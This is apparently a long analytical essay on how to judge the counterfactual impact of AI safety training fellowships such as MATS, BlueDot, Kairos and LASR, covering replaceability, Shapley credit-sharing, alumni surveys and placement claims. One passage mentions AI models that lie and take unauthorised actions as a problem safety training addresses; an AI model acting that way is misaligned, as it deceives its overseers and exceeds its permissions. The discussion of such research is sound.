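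Kidd first described the 27% figure as the share of alumni at frontier labs. Scholl said that in Kidd's position he would be very alarmed by such a number. Kidd then corrected the description, saying that 27% of the alumni who work on AI safety do so at for-profit companies, which can include small safety startups as well as frontier labs. That is 22% of all alumni, and the share who work on safety at frontier labs is smaller.

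### The break-even sum

In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety offsets 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers. Kidd now thinks the number is probably closer to 100, though he still considers 10 reasonable. Let *s* be the number of alumni in safety, *c* the number in capabilities, and *k* the number of capabilities researchers that one safety researcher offsets. The programme's net effect, measured in safety researchers, is then:

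*s* − *c* / *k*

Suppose that 80 of every 100 alumni work in safety and 10 in capabilities, and that each safety researcher does *k* times as much good as a capabilities researcher does harm. The net effect, measured in safety researchers, is 78 if *k* is 5, 79 if it is 10, and 79.9 if it is 100. It reaches zero only if *k* falls to one-eighth, meaning that each capabilities researcher does eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

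Some of the 80 would have worked on safety without MATS. But even if MATS was responsible for only eight of the 80 and for all ten capabilities researchers, its net effect would be positive at any of Kidd's values for *k*.

His values of *k* assume that most capabilities researchers do work of little consequence. This is doubtful for the 2% of alumni at frontier labs, who may each do far more than a typical capabilities researcher. If each of those two people per 100 alumni counted as 20 typical capabilities researchers and *k* were 10, together they would cancel four safety researchers. The other eight capabilities researchers would cancel slightly less than one more, so the total would still be about 75. Only someone as influential as the founder of a major AI company could change it dramatically.

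Another commenter under Bergal's post defended MATS with a different calculation. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that adds 500 people to each group lowers the ratio from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, which the commenter counted as a clear improvement. But by that measure, a programme that sent ten graduates into capabilities for every one it sent into safety would do no harm, because the ratio would stay the same. The calculation assumes that the balance between the two groups matters and that the speed of AI development doesn't.

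### Whether safety jobs at AI companies count

The calculation so far counts every safety job as a benefit. The table shows the net effect per 100 alumni if we count the 22 who work on safety at for-profit companies differently. The other 58 safety workers and the 10 capabilities researchers are counted as before.

| Value of a safety job at a company | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
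| As useful as other safety jobs | 78 | 79 | 80 |
| Worth nothing | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| As harmful as a typical capabilities job | 52 | 55 | 58 |
| As harmful as another safety job is useful | 34 | 35 | 36 |

Kidd changed his mind about *k*, raising it from 5 or 10 to perhaps 100, but this hardly affects the result. The result can fall by more than half depending on how one views company safety teams.

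The result stays positive throughout the table, but with a much smaller margin for error. If company safety jobs count as capabilities jobs, the programme has produced 58 safety researchers and 32 capabilities researchers. It then breaks even if a capabilities researcher does 1.8 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good, rather than eight times. Someone who also thinks that half of the 58 do useless research would count only 29 useful safety researchers against the 32, and would judge the programme harmful if one capabilities researcher does as much harm as one useful safety researcher does good.

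Habryka is close to this position. He doubts that easily scaled safety research has reduced the danger, and he also thinks that working at the companies has pressured many researchers to understate it. He bases his doubt about the research on Kimi K2, a model from outside the leading American companies that seems to him about as well aligned as Anthropic's models. This is weak evidence even if he is right about Kimi K2, since its developers could have used methods that safety researchers elsewhere had published.

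Another commenter objected that much safety work makes today's models behave well enough for companies to use and sell, but may fail once models become far more capable. Such work could speed up AI development without solving the hardest part of the problem. The commenter did not accept the most extreme version of this argument but knew people who did.

A defender of company safety work replied to Habryka that training models to lie less and take fewer unauthorised actions is valuable. The defender argued that dangerous behaviour is easier to spot in a model that rarely misbehaves by accident, and that researchers could use mostly trustworthy models to help with later safety work. The defender thought there was a better than even chance that ordinary methods, carried out well, would be enough to reach that stage. The main drawback, in the defender's view, was that AI companies might look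 more competent than they are. Habryka agreed that some of this training could help, but expected most of what startups sold as safety to make models more capable and do little else.

Even funders who think the company jobs are useful may have a reason to hesitate. One commenter asked why scarce charitable money should pay to find and train staff for some of the richest companies in the world. Kidd observes that Anthropic still has trouble finding people who share its mission, particularly for its safety teams, so a programme may supply people the company could not easily find.

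MATS could narrow the disagreement by publishing how many alumni work at each frontier lab, on which teams, and in what roles. Readers could then judge for themselves whether each job helps or does harm. Kidd counts an alumnus on an Anthropic safety team in the programme's favour, while a severe critic would count the same person against it. Neither can tell from the published figures how many such alumni there are.

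## What counterfactual impact means and how to calculate it

When a fellow finishes a programme and takes a job at an AI safety organisation, the placement may have added nobody to the field's workforce if the fellow would have entered the field anyway, or if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. An evaluator has to consider both possibilities before giving the programme credit.

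### The basic calculation

Consider an imaginary programme that costs $3 million and has 100 graduates, 80 of whom enter the field. Sixty of the 80 would have entered without it, which leaves 20 added entrants. Employers would have filled half of those 20 posts equally well with someone else, so the programme makes a net addition of 10 people. In words:

Net additions = (graduates who enter the field − graduates who would have entered anyway) × share of the remaining posts that nobody equally good would have filled

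Let *E* be the number who enter, *A* the number who would have entered anyway, and *r* the share of the remaining posts that someone equally good would have filled. The net addition *I* is then:

*I* = (*E* − *A*) × (1 − *r*) = (80 − 60) × (1 − 0.5) = 10

| What the evaluator counts | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Placements | 80 | $37,500 |
| Added entrants | 20 | $150,000 |
| Net additions | 10 | $300,000 |

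A funder who compared one programme's cost per placement with another's cost per net addition could be wrong by a factor of eight. The cost per net addition is also very sensitive to *A*, which nobody can observe. If 70 graduates would have entered anyway instead of 60, the same 80 placements produce a net addition of 5, at $600,000 each. If 50 would have, the net addition is 15, at $200,000 each.

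Evaluators of public programmes have long made similar deductions. English Partnerships' *Additionality Guide* (2008), written for regeneration projects in England, uses "deadweight" for results that would have happened anyway and "displacement" for gains that come at the expense of others in the target area. Deadweight in the imaginary programme is 75%, because 60 of the 80 entrants would have come anyway. The guide reports deadweight of about 15% for training under City Challenge, an urban regeneration scheme, but 83% for generic business support elsewhere. Because the figures vary so much, an evaluator can't safely borrow one from another programme. A fellowship that accepts 5% of applicants probably selects people with far more alternatives than those on a training scheme in a deprived area.

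City Challenge managers estimated that, on average, 31% of the projects' results would have happened anyway (the "deadweight"), while the people the projects helped estimated 17%. The beneficiaries gave the projects more credit than the managers did, which is a reason for caution about asking graduates what a programme did for them.

The answer for each graduate can be a probability rather than a yes or no. The National Indigenous Australians Agency's *Appendix 5. SROI Filters* grades deadweight in five steps, from 0% for an outcome that would not have occurred otherwise to 100% for one that would have occurred anyway. If 50 of the 80 entrants would certainly have come anyway, 20 had an even chance of doing so and 10 would not have come, *A* is 50 + 10 + 0, or 60 again.

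### When someone else would have taken the job

In its early years, 80,000 Hours used the idea of replaceability to warn people against taking credit for everything they did at work. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has not saved 100 additional lives if another surgeon would have done most of them. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes making this sound too simple, and worried that it had put some people off good jobs.

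It gave three reasons why a job's true impact may be close to its apparent impact. The employer might leave the post empty, the next candidate might be much worse, and the candidate who misses out might do something else useful. Suppose the imaginary programme's graduates displace 10 equally good people, and four of them take other safety jobs that would have stayed empty. The programme's net addition then rises from 10 people to 14, and the cost per added person falls to about $214,000.

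*How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) points out that the gap between the best candidate and the next depends on how ability varies among applicants. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and their potential output follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. On average, the best applicant would produce about 150 and the second best about 143, so an employer who had to hire the second best would lose only about 5% of the output.

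Suppose output follows a Pareto distribution, a standard model of long tails, in which the top 1% of people produce 10% of the total. The best applicant's expected output is then twice the second best's, however many people apply. In practice, employers cannot reliably identify the best applicant, so the gap between the person they hire and the runner-up will usually be smaller.

Replacement also depends on how the employer hires. An employer with one slot to fill turns someone else away when it hires a graduate. *Slot hiring vs bar hiring* describes the alternative, in which the employer uses a fixed bar, as ML4Good's selectors do. If the employer has the money and managers to take everyone who passes, hiring a graduate displaces nobody and *r* is zero. For most junior research jobs in AI safety, *r* is probably well above zero because there are many applicants.

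### Starting earlier

The programme can still have an impact through acceleration, by getting the 60 graduates who would have entered the field anyway to start sooner. If they start six months early, the programme adds 60 × 0.5 = 30 person-years of work before any deduction for replacement. In research on housing support, the UK government (2023) likewise counts bringing a result forward as part of an intervention's additional effect.

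Replacement applies here too. If equally good people would have done half of that work during the six months, 15 person-years remain. Comparing these 15 person-years with the 10 net additions requires assuming how long added entrants stay in the field.

| Years each added entrant works in the field | Person-years from net additions | Person-years from acceleration | Cost per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
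| 2 | 20 | 15 | $86,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | $46,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 15 | $26,000 |

The table assumes that accelerated graduates stop working at the same date regardless of when they start, for instance because transformative AI arrives. If they instead work for a fixed number of years, the programme only makes their work happen earlier, which helps to the extent that safety research is more valuable now than later.

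Acceleration matters most to people with short timelines. If only two useful years remain, it accounts for over 40% of the imaginary programme's benefit. Kidd, who expects advanced AI fairly soon, says MATS's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't expect every graduate's job to depend on the programme. That aim is coherent, but a placement rate is a poor way to measure whether MATS achieves it. MATS would need to know how much sooner its fellows started useful work than similar people who did not take part.

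### What a placement count misses

Programmes also screen people for employers. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, described in the unsigned analysis of its selection data, 32 respondents mentioned greater skill, 30 credited the programme with strengthening their CV and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV may only move a graduate ahead of an equally good applicant, which helps the graduate but not the field. It helps the field if employers learn something true from it that they would otherwise have struggled to find out.

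The time saved is probably a modest benefit. If each of the 80 hires in the imaginary programme spares an employer 50 hours of interviews and work tests, the total is 4,000 hours, or about two person-years. Better hiring choices could be worth much more. If good references lead employers to people who are 5% more productive than those they would have picked, the gain across 80 hires equals the work of four more people each year. Employers could help measure the time saved by estimating what they would have spent to find the same person.

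A programme may also move people who would have entered the field anyway into more useful roles. For example, an experienced manager who had been aiming for a research job might take a management job instead. If ten of the 60 who would have entered anyway become twice as useful as they would have been, the gain equals ten more entrants, before adjusting for replacement. The basic calculation leaves out this gain.

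### Apollo Research and Timaeus

The largest omission may be new organisations, because founders create jobs instead of competing for them. In MATS's profile *Marius Hobbhahn*, Hobbhahn says "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He explains that founders have to know and trust each other, and that the fellowship let him and others learn what everyone was working on, watch their research progress and get to know them without committing to anything. His CV dates his role at Apollo from May 2023, soon after his MATS cohort.

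By 2026 Apollo's evaluations had become part of how leading companies test their models. The Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* reports that they appear in the system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, among others.

Jesse Hoogland, from the same cohort, directs Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested in the subject as a fellow and helped to organise two conferences that led to Timaeus's research agenda, developmental interpretability. He calls the programme "the inflection point that set me up to become a technical AI safety researcher". But he has said that something like the agenda would probably have appeared anyway, and that "we" probably accelerated it by more than a year. Timaeus therefore looks partly like a case of acceleration,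 while Apollo looks more like something new.

Timaeus hired several research assistants around its launch, and a count of MATS placements would include only those who were MATS alumni. Suppose one graduate of the imaginary programme founds an organisation with 20 staff, half of whom would not otherwise have worked on safety. Those ten people double the programme's net addition and halve its cost per additional person to $150,000. The evaluator would still have to consider what the organisation's funders would otherwise have done with their money.

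Hobbhahn is well placed to say whether his team would have formed without MATS, but less able to say whether other people would have started a similar organisation a year later, in London or elsewhere, with the same funders. MATS also uses both founders' statements in its advertising, so they are testimonials as well as evidence. They are still much more informative than general thanks, because Hobbhahn explains how the programme made the difference, and someone could check his account with his co-founders.

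### When a few people matter most

Suppose 77 of the imaginary programme's 80 entrants each produce one unit of useful work a year and the other three each produce 30, so those three produce more than half of the total. An evaluator who multiplied the 10 net additions by the average output, about 2.1 units, would credit the programme with 21 units a year.

That answer is wrong whether or not any of the three would have entered anyway. If all three would have, the 20 added entrants are ordinary and the programme adds 10 units of annual output, at $300,000 each. If one of the three is an added entrant, and the employer would otherwise have hired someone ordinary, the programme adds 38.5 units, at about $78,000 each. Even if the programme affects exceptional people the same way as everyone else, there is a 42% chance that none of the three is among the 20 added entrants, so two equally good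 programmes could look very different after one cohort.

Organisers and evaluators disagree about whether a programme affects its strongest applicants most or least. A selector for the ML4Good camps says a group of 15 is run mainly for its best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. On this view, a study of borderline applicants would miss most of the programme's value. An evaluation specialist replied that such impressive people are the most likely to find their way into AI safety without help, so the programme causes less of what they achieve.

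Both could be right about the people they describe. A programme's effect on someone is roughly the value of their work multiplied by the change in their chance of doing it. If a fellowship raises a borderline applicant's chance of entering the field from 40% to 80%, and their work is worth 1 unit a year, the expected gain is 0.4 units a year. For an outstanding applicant whose work is worth 10 units a year, raising the chance from 90% to 95% gains 0.5 units a year, but raising it to only 92% gains 0.2. The dispute depends on whether, as applicants get stronger, their chance of entering the field anyway rises faster than the value of their work.

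Hobbhahn's career supports parts of both arguments. Before MATS he already had a stipend for AI safety research and a part-time research fellowship at Epoch, so he would very probably have worked in the field anyway, and MATS would get no credit for him under the basic calculation. Yet if his account of Apollo is right, he is probably among the fellows who mattered most to the programme's impact. There is much better evidence that strong applicants would have found some job in AI safety than that they would have found the same co-founders.

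### Sharing credit between programmes

ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a funder's record of a $30,103 research stipend awarded to him in July 2022, lists the founding of Apollo among the stipend's outcomes. MATS also claims the founding as an outcome. Open Philanthropy recommended a $2,178,700 grant to Apollo, so it could reasonably claim part of the credit too. All three contributions may have been necessary. But if each organisation counts Apollo in full, adding up their reports will count it three times.

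Counterfactual credit can also add up to less than the total impact. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so neither gets any counterfactual credit. He proposes the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. To calculate it, an evaluator imagines the contributors arriving in every possible order and averages how much each one adds on arrival across all the orders.

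Suppose 100 people take both an introductory course and a fellowship, and 90 of them enter the field. Of the 100, 20 would have entered with neither programme, 40 with the course alone, and 50 with the fellowship alone. Together the programmes caused 70 entries (90 − 20).

| | Course | Fellowship | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds if it comes first | 40 − 20 = 20 | 50 − 20 = 30 | – |
| Adds if it comes second (counterfactual credit) | 90 − 50 = 40 | 90 − 40 = 50 | 90 |
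| Shapley value (average of the two) | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The counterfactual figures exceed the true total by 20 because each programme makes the other more effective. The Shapley values always add up to the total. They also give some credit to programmes that could have replaced each other. If either the course or the fellowship had been enough by itself, each would get half the credit.

Sempere thinks people should also use Shapley values to choose their projects. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needs both of them. That is more than the 10 each could claim for a separate project, but the two separate projects would produce 20 units in total. The joint project gives each of them a Shapley value of only 7.5,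 so if they went by Shapley value they would choose the separate projects.

But suppose Bob has already paid his half of the joint project and cannot get it back. Alice can now add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding her own. She should complete it, although her Shapley value from it is still 7.5. If neither has paid, they can compare the totals, 15 and 20 units, and agree on the better plan. Funders deciding what to do next therefore need good counterfactual estimates and some coordination. In the table, the field would lose 50 entrants if the fellowship closed and the course continued, and a funder who relied on the Shapley value of 40 would underestimate the loss.

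Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit afterwards, but they still depend on who counts as a contributor. Sempere imagines a charity that sends reminders to help an Indian state vaccinate more people. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that all had to take part. A fellowship's share of the credit for someone's career would shrink in the same way if its funder, the mentor and the employer were each necessary and each counted as a contributor.

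Shapley values give employers a larger share of the credit when there are more applicants. In another of Sempere's examples, a job produces 100 units of impact and any of three otherwise idle people could do it. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero. The employer's Shapley value is 75, and each applicant's is about 8. With only one applicant, the split would be 50 each. By this rule, a programme that trains founders gets more credit when more people are competing for jobs.

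### Why every measure is a proxy

Most people who fund these programmes want to lower the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody can observe that risk directly. Suppose all AI safety work together reduces the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The catastrophe will either happen or not, and nobody could tell from that one outcome whether the chance had been 10% or 9%. The effect of ten more researchers would be far too small to detect even if history could be rerun many times.

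Evaluators therefore count things that ought to lead to lower risk. A graduate takes a job, does research, and publishes it. Developers may then adopt the result, which may make their systems safer. Jobs and papers are easy to count but come early in this sequence. OpenAI and Anthropic's use of Apollo's evaluations comes later, so it is better evidence than Apollo's headcount, but it does not show whether either company changed a dangerous system because of a test.

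Waiting longer to judge a programme helps only up to a point. Kidd expects a fellowship's most important results, such as new organisations and influential research, to appear 6 to 18 months after it ends, but even then people may disagree about whether a result is good. He gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers disagree about whether this method is good or bad for safety, so they could agree that a programme led ten graduates to spend their careers improving it and still disagree about whether the programme did good.

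## What participants' own reports show

Most programmes that try to find out how many of their graduates would have entered the field anyway do so by asking them. Graduates know their own plans better than anyone else does, but they can only guess what they would have done without the programme. Many also like the people asking, which may lead them to overstate the programme's effect.

### The MATS alumni survey of 2024

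The fullest published survey comes from MATS, which in early to mid-2024 asked alumni of its first four programmes (up to Summer 2023) about their careers since. Seventy-two replied, a response rate of 46%, so about 157 people must have been eligible.

Of those who replied, 78% worked on alignment: 49% (about 35 people) had a job or internship in alignment or AI control, and 29% (about 21) were doing alignment research independently. The 78% includes both independent researchers who do excellent work on a grant and those who are filling the time between job applications.

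MATS asked about counterfactual impact most directly in its questions on publications. Among respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Since only the roughly 49 respondents who had published could sensibly answer, this is probably about 38 people, or just over half of all respondents.

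The 78% combines two very different answers, "possibly" and "probably". If "possibly" means a 30% chance that the publication would not have happened without MATS, and "probably" means a 75% chance, then MATS was responsible for between about 23% of the publications (if everyone in the 78% chose "possibly") and about 59% (if they all chose "probably").

Ten per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. If these groups gained nine months and three months on average, the average gain across everyone was little more than one month. This only weakly tests Kidd's aim of acceleration, because it measures how much sooner research appeared rather than how much sooner careers began.

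MATS also asked whether the programme had done any harm and published critical answers, which makes the rest of the survey more credible. One person said MATS had slowed their involvement in the AI safety community and left them feeling that they had no place in it. Another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

### Alumni who did not answer

More than half of the eligible alumni did not reply, so the true share working on alignment depends heavily on what they were doing.

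| Non-respondents working on alignment | All eligible alumni working on alignment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The true share in 2024 was probably below 78%. Someone who has left the field has less reason to open an email from MATS, and may not enjoy reporting what happened. People in demanding new jobs also ignore surveys, which would make the figure too low, but this effect is probably smaller.

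Survey researchers often treat people who answer late as a rough guide to those who never answer. Two of the three alumni who reported capabilities work replied late, and MATS says that several other alumni also replied late. If there were ten late replies, two of the ten came from people in capabilities work, compared with one of the 72 earlier replies. Two people are far too few to show that the alumni who never replied had moved further from safety work, but the pattern is consistent with that possibility.

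MATS could fill most of this gap without another survey, because people usually make their employers public. It said in 2024 that it was looking up where every alumnus worked and would publish the results separately. MATS advertises an 80% placement rate, which its call for the Winter 2026 cohort applies to alumni who graduated before 2025. This figure may come from that search. If so, it is much better evidence of placement than the survey, and it suggests that non-response distorted the survey's 78% less than it could have. It still does not show how many of these alumni would have been in such jobs without MATS.

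### What fellows would have done instead

Thirty per cent of respondents said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 thought this was possibly the survey's most significant finding. People willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have reached alignment research without it, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the programme's effect.

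The 30% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In an earlier survey, some alumni told MATS they would have accepted so little because they had savings, other funding or jobs to return to, and because housing, food and office space were free. They also knew by then how much the fellowship had been worth to them. A person may accept no pay because no other programme offers the same mentor, and the fellowship could then matter a great deal to their career.

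Asking fellows about their alternatives is more informative before the programme has changed their plans. At the start of the Winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely have been doing that winter if it did not exist. In reply, 24% said they would have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. As many as 37% would therefore have been doing some kind of alignment research.

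These answers cover only what participants would otherwise have done for one winter. Someone who would have worked at a technology company might have joined a safety team a year later, and someone who would have done research alone might have given up by spring. MATS could survey the same people again after two years and compare their careers with what they had expected.

Kidd relies on what fellows choose rather than what they report. MATS does not pay very much, and it carries less prestige than a full-time job at METR, Apollo or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. So Kidd reasons that the best applicants would presumably have taken such a job if they could get one. This is good evidence that most fellows had no better offer when they accepted their place. But MATS selects people with excellent prospects, many of whom might have had such an offer six months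 later.

### Newer results from MATS

Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, which it does not appear to have published yet. The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data includes some results from a survey in the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents. If MATS invited all of the roughly 446 fellows it counted at about that time, about 28% replied, well below the 2024 response rate.

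These results are difficult to use. The table implies that about 95% of the respondents it covers worked at an AI safety organisation, but the commentary below it gives a range of 50% to somewhat over 80%. The table also implies that 81% worked at a frontier lab. According to Kidd, about 22% of all alumni do safety work at for-profit companies of any kind. These two figures are hard to reconcile unless almost everyone at those companies responded and few others did.

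The analysis's overview, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond and recommends treating the survey results as an upper bound. This is sensible, but with an upper bound of 95%, the true figure could still be almost anything.

### Coefficient Giving's surveys

Coefficient Giving worked in the opposite direction from MATS, starting with people already in or near the field and asking how they had got there. Asya Bergal describes two such surveys, from 2020 and 2023, which her team ran partly to evaluate its own grants. Each went to a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed relatively likely to do so. Recipients included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and field-building organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers.

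For one question, respondents had to list the four most important influences on their career, without options to choose from. The open format was a good choice, because a list of programmes would have reminded people of them. Some respondents named a partner or their own curiosity.

In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Her team sorted the answers into categories by hand, a process she calls somewhat subjective. The table lists the three most common influences of any kind that the team funded, one writer for comparison, and three technical training programmes.

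| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

The three training programmes account for at most 18 people, or about 5% of respondents, so the 60% is mainly evidence about student groups, careers advice and conferences. Even a funder who fully accepted that figure would learn very little from it about whether to double the size of a fellowship. The low count does not mean that MATS was failing, since it had existed for less than two years and had few alumni.

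The survey also can't show how often any of these programmes work, because it left out most of the people they didn't affect. It would never have reached a student who attended a university group for a term and then became a dentist, or someone who found the group off-putting and decided to avoid the subject. About 197 respondents named something the team funded, which would be one in ten if the funded programmes had reached 2,000 people and one in 200 if they had reached 40,000.

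People may also name an influence that their career did not depend on. If nearly everyone curious about AI safety joins a student group when there is one nearby, most people who enter the field will have been members, even if membership changes nobody's mind. So will most of those who lose interest. Coefficient Giving could check for this by asking the same question of people who considered the field but went elsewhere.

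The 60% also depends on what the team chose to fund. A funder can raise such a figure by giving grants to organisations that are already popular, without influencing any more careers. Some respondents may also have wanted to please the funder. Fourteen respondents listed the funder among their top four influences.

More survey respondents credit something an organiser set up to draw people into this work than would be expected if they had got there by luck and temperament alone. This makes Bergal's claim that careers can be influenced more plausible, but the surveys don't measure how much that influence costs or how often it fails.

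### The audit of 17 programmes

The 2026 audit examined whether programmes publish enough for an outsider to judge their claims. The auditor, who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, used AI to search for published evidence, then checked each figure against the live page.

| What the programme has done | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants | 0 |
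| Given the response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

The fourth row matters because an organisation that sees its results before choosing a measure can report whichever one looks best. A programme with disappointing job placements might report publications instead or, if it has few of those, how many alumni "remain engaged".

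The 17 entries overlap somewhat. Kairos appears once as an organisation and three more times through programmes it now runs: SPAR, Pathfinder (which supports university groups) and the Global Challenges Project (which runs workshops). The main finding still looks sound, because Kidd and ML4Good both replied to the audit and neither pointed to a comparison group that the auditor had missed.

The auditor also thought that the best-funded organisations shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which has one of the smaller budgets, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd replied that this was a selection effect. He believed the Camp had commissioned the assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded organisations had little reason to do so. He added that MATS, the best-funded of these programmes, tries to share a lot of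 data, and the auditor agreed that it was among the most transparent.

Kidd's explanation is probably right, but it is not much of a defence of the field. If a programme can raise tens of millions of dollars without public evidence of its effect, its staff will reasonably spend their time on other things.

### Placement rates at their source

BlueDot Impact says on its site that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. The auditor found no definition of an impactful role, no figure for how many graduates the percentage is based on, and no description of the method. BlueDot also advertises more than 10,000 alumni, and 25% of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, more than twice the field's estimated full-time workforce. BlueDot must either count jobs very generously or apply the 25% to a smaller group of graduates.

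LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week research programme in London, says in its call for Winter 2027 that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It gave the same figure in its call for Summer 2026 and in an older call. In the older call, it added that "many more" had continued working with their supervisors, although the 90% figure leaves at most 10% of alumni to fit that description. Each cohort adds people to the total, so a figure that is the same in all three calls is probably rounded or out of date.

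"Have gone on to work" may also include people who took a safety job and later left it, whereas MATS counts people who work in the field now. LASR recommends its programme to people who want to join a technical safety team within the next year. A programme that selects well from people with that plan could have a high placement rate even if it taught them nothing.

The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe, reports 70%, or 58 of 83 alumni, so readers at least know how many people the percentage describes. The auditor found the claim only in an appeal for donations.

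Some people may appear in several programmes' figures. Chris Clay, who collected more than 600 career profiles from nine fellowships, found that over 10% of fellows went on to do another fellowship. If a programme counts a further fellowship as working in AI safety, its placement rate rises even though no employer has hired those fellows.

The auditor was less fair to Kairos, writing that it had raised $50 million on a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. Kairos (2026) did use those words, but the 80 were the successes it found, not everyone it examined. It used an AI agent to search the records of all its past programmes, then checked by hand whether each person had a full-time role at what it considered a core AI safety organisation. Kairos also doesn't say that Coefficient Giving based the $50 million grant on this review.

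The retrospective is still hard to interpret, because Kairos does not say how many people took part in those programmes. Eighty successes would be 10% of 800 participants but under 3% of 3,000. Kairos attributes a large fraction of the 80 careers mainly to its own work, partly because many of these people had had no contact with any other AI safety programme. This is a good reason not to share the credit with MATS or BlueDot, but some of these people might have entered the field without any programme.

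Kairos also reports that its most promising participants now take about 5 to 9 months to start having an impact, down from an earlier estimate of 1 to 3 years. It thinks the main reason is that people feel more urgency about AI. If so, people who never joined a Kairos programme are probably moving faster too. A programme that compares this year's participants with those of two years ago would then mistake this wider change for its own effect.

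One commenter on the audit argued that programmes at this stage should stop worrying about whether they work, choose a short-term performance measure, and put someone talented in charge of improving it. The problem with this advice is that the measure can rise without the programme improving. The easiest way to raise a placement rate is to admit people who would have been placed anyway, so a manager focused on raising it could make the programme less useful every year.

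### Checking against earlier plans

BlueDot has much better evidence about an older course than about its current ones. Its staff traced the 342 people admitted to the 2022 alignment course using online profiles and a January 2024 survey, so they could classify even people who had not answered the survey. They also had the application forms, in which people had described their experience and career plans before the course.

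| Group | People | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Working roughly full-time on AI safety at the time of the follow-up | 123 | 36% |
| Of these, not yet working on it when admitted | 105 | 31% |
| Of these, had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when applying | 20 | 6% |

BlueDot thinks most of the 20 would not have entered the field without the course. It relies on the other 85 people's own accounts for its claim that they found useful roles sooner and did better work in them. The headline figure of 36% falls to about 6% when counting only people whose plans clearly changed.

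The 6% could be too low. Applicants to an AI safety course have a reason to say they want an AI safety career, so some of the 85 may have been less committed than they sounded. It could also be too high, because ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 drew many people's attention to AI, including some who had never taken a course. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course with a colleague, wrote in 2024 that people enrol because they are already interested, so organisers will never know which later steps the course caused.

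### Memory and gratitude

Even a survey that everyone answered would depend on what people remember. A fellowship is easier to remember than a friend's remark or a blog post read at sixteen, because it has a name and a start date and people talk about it for years. Surveys of influences therefore probably give programmes too much credit relative to less memorable influences.

Graduates may also understate what a programme did for them. Someone who has spent three years in AI safety may feel that they were always going to end up there, and forget how close they came to taking another job. They may also give the programme too little credit because people like to think they earned their success.

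Gratitude has the opposite effect, and I expect it to be stronger after a programme like MATS, which houses, feeds and pays its fellows and introduces many of them to their closest colleagues.

One respondent to the 2024 survey called the programme the most significant event of their life apart from reading a series of essays. Some alumni still want a reference from their mentor, and they can guess that MATS will show the survey results to funders. The beneficiaries of City Challenge were also generous with credit, so an upward bias in these reports seems more likely overall than a downward one.

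Errors in the same direction multiply. If 78% of the 157 eligible alumni in the 2024 survey work in the field, and 40% of those would not be there without MATS, the programme has added 49 people. If the true shares are 63% and 25%, it has added 25. Neither correction is extreme, but together they roughly halve the estimate.

### Evaluations that funders have not published

Kidd says Coefficient Giving has carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never shared them publicly. He expects it did the same for its other large grantees. If he is right, Coefficient Giving knows more about its grantees' impact than the public evidence shows.

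He also suspected that these investigations were better than an outsider's would be. Coefficient Giving employs a large share of the people who know how to assess AI safety work, which takes detailed technical knowledge as well as skill with data. He agreed that an independent analysis by an equally capable team would be better. He would like to fund an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, if he did not have an obvious conflict of interest.

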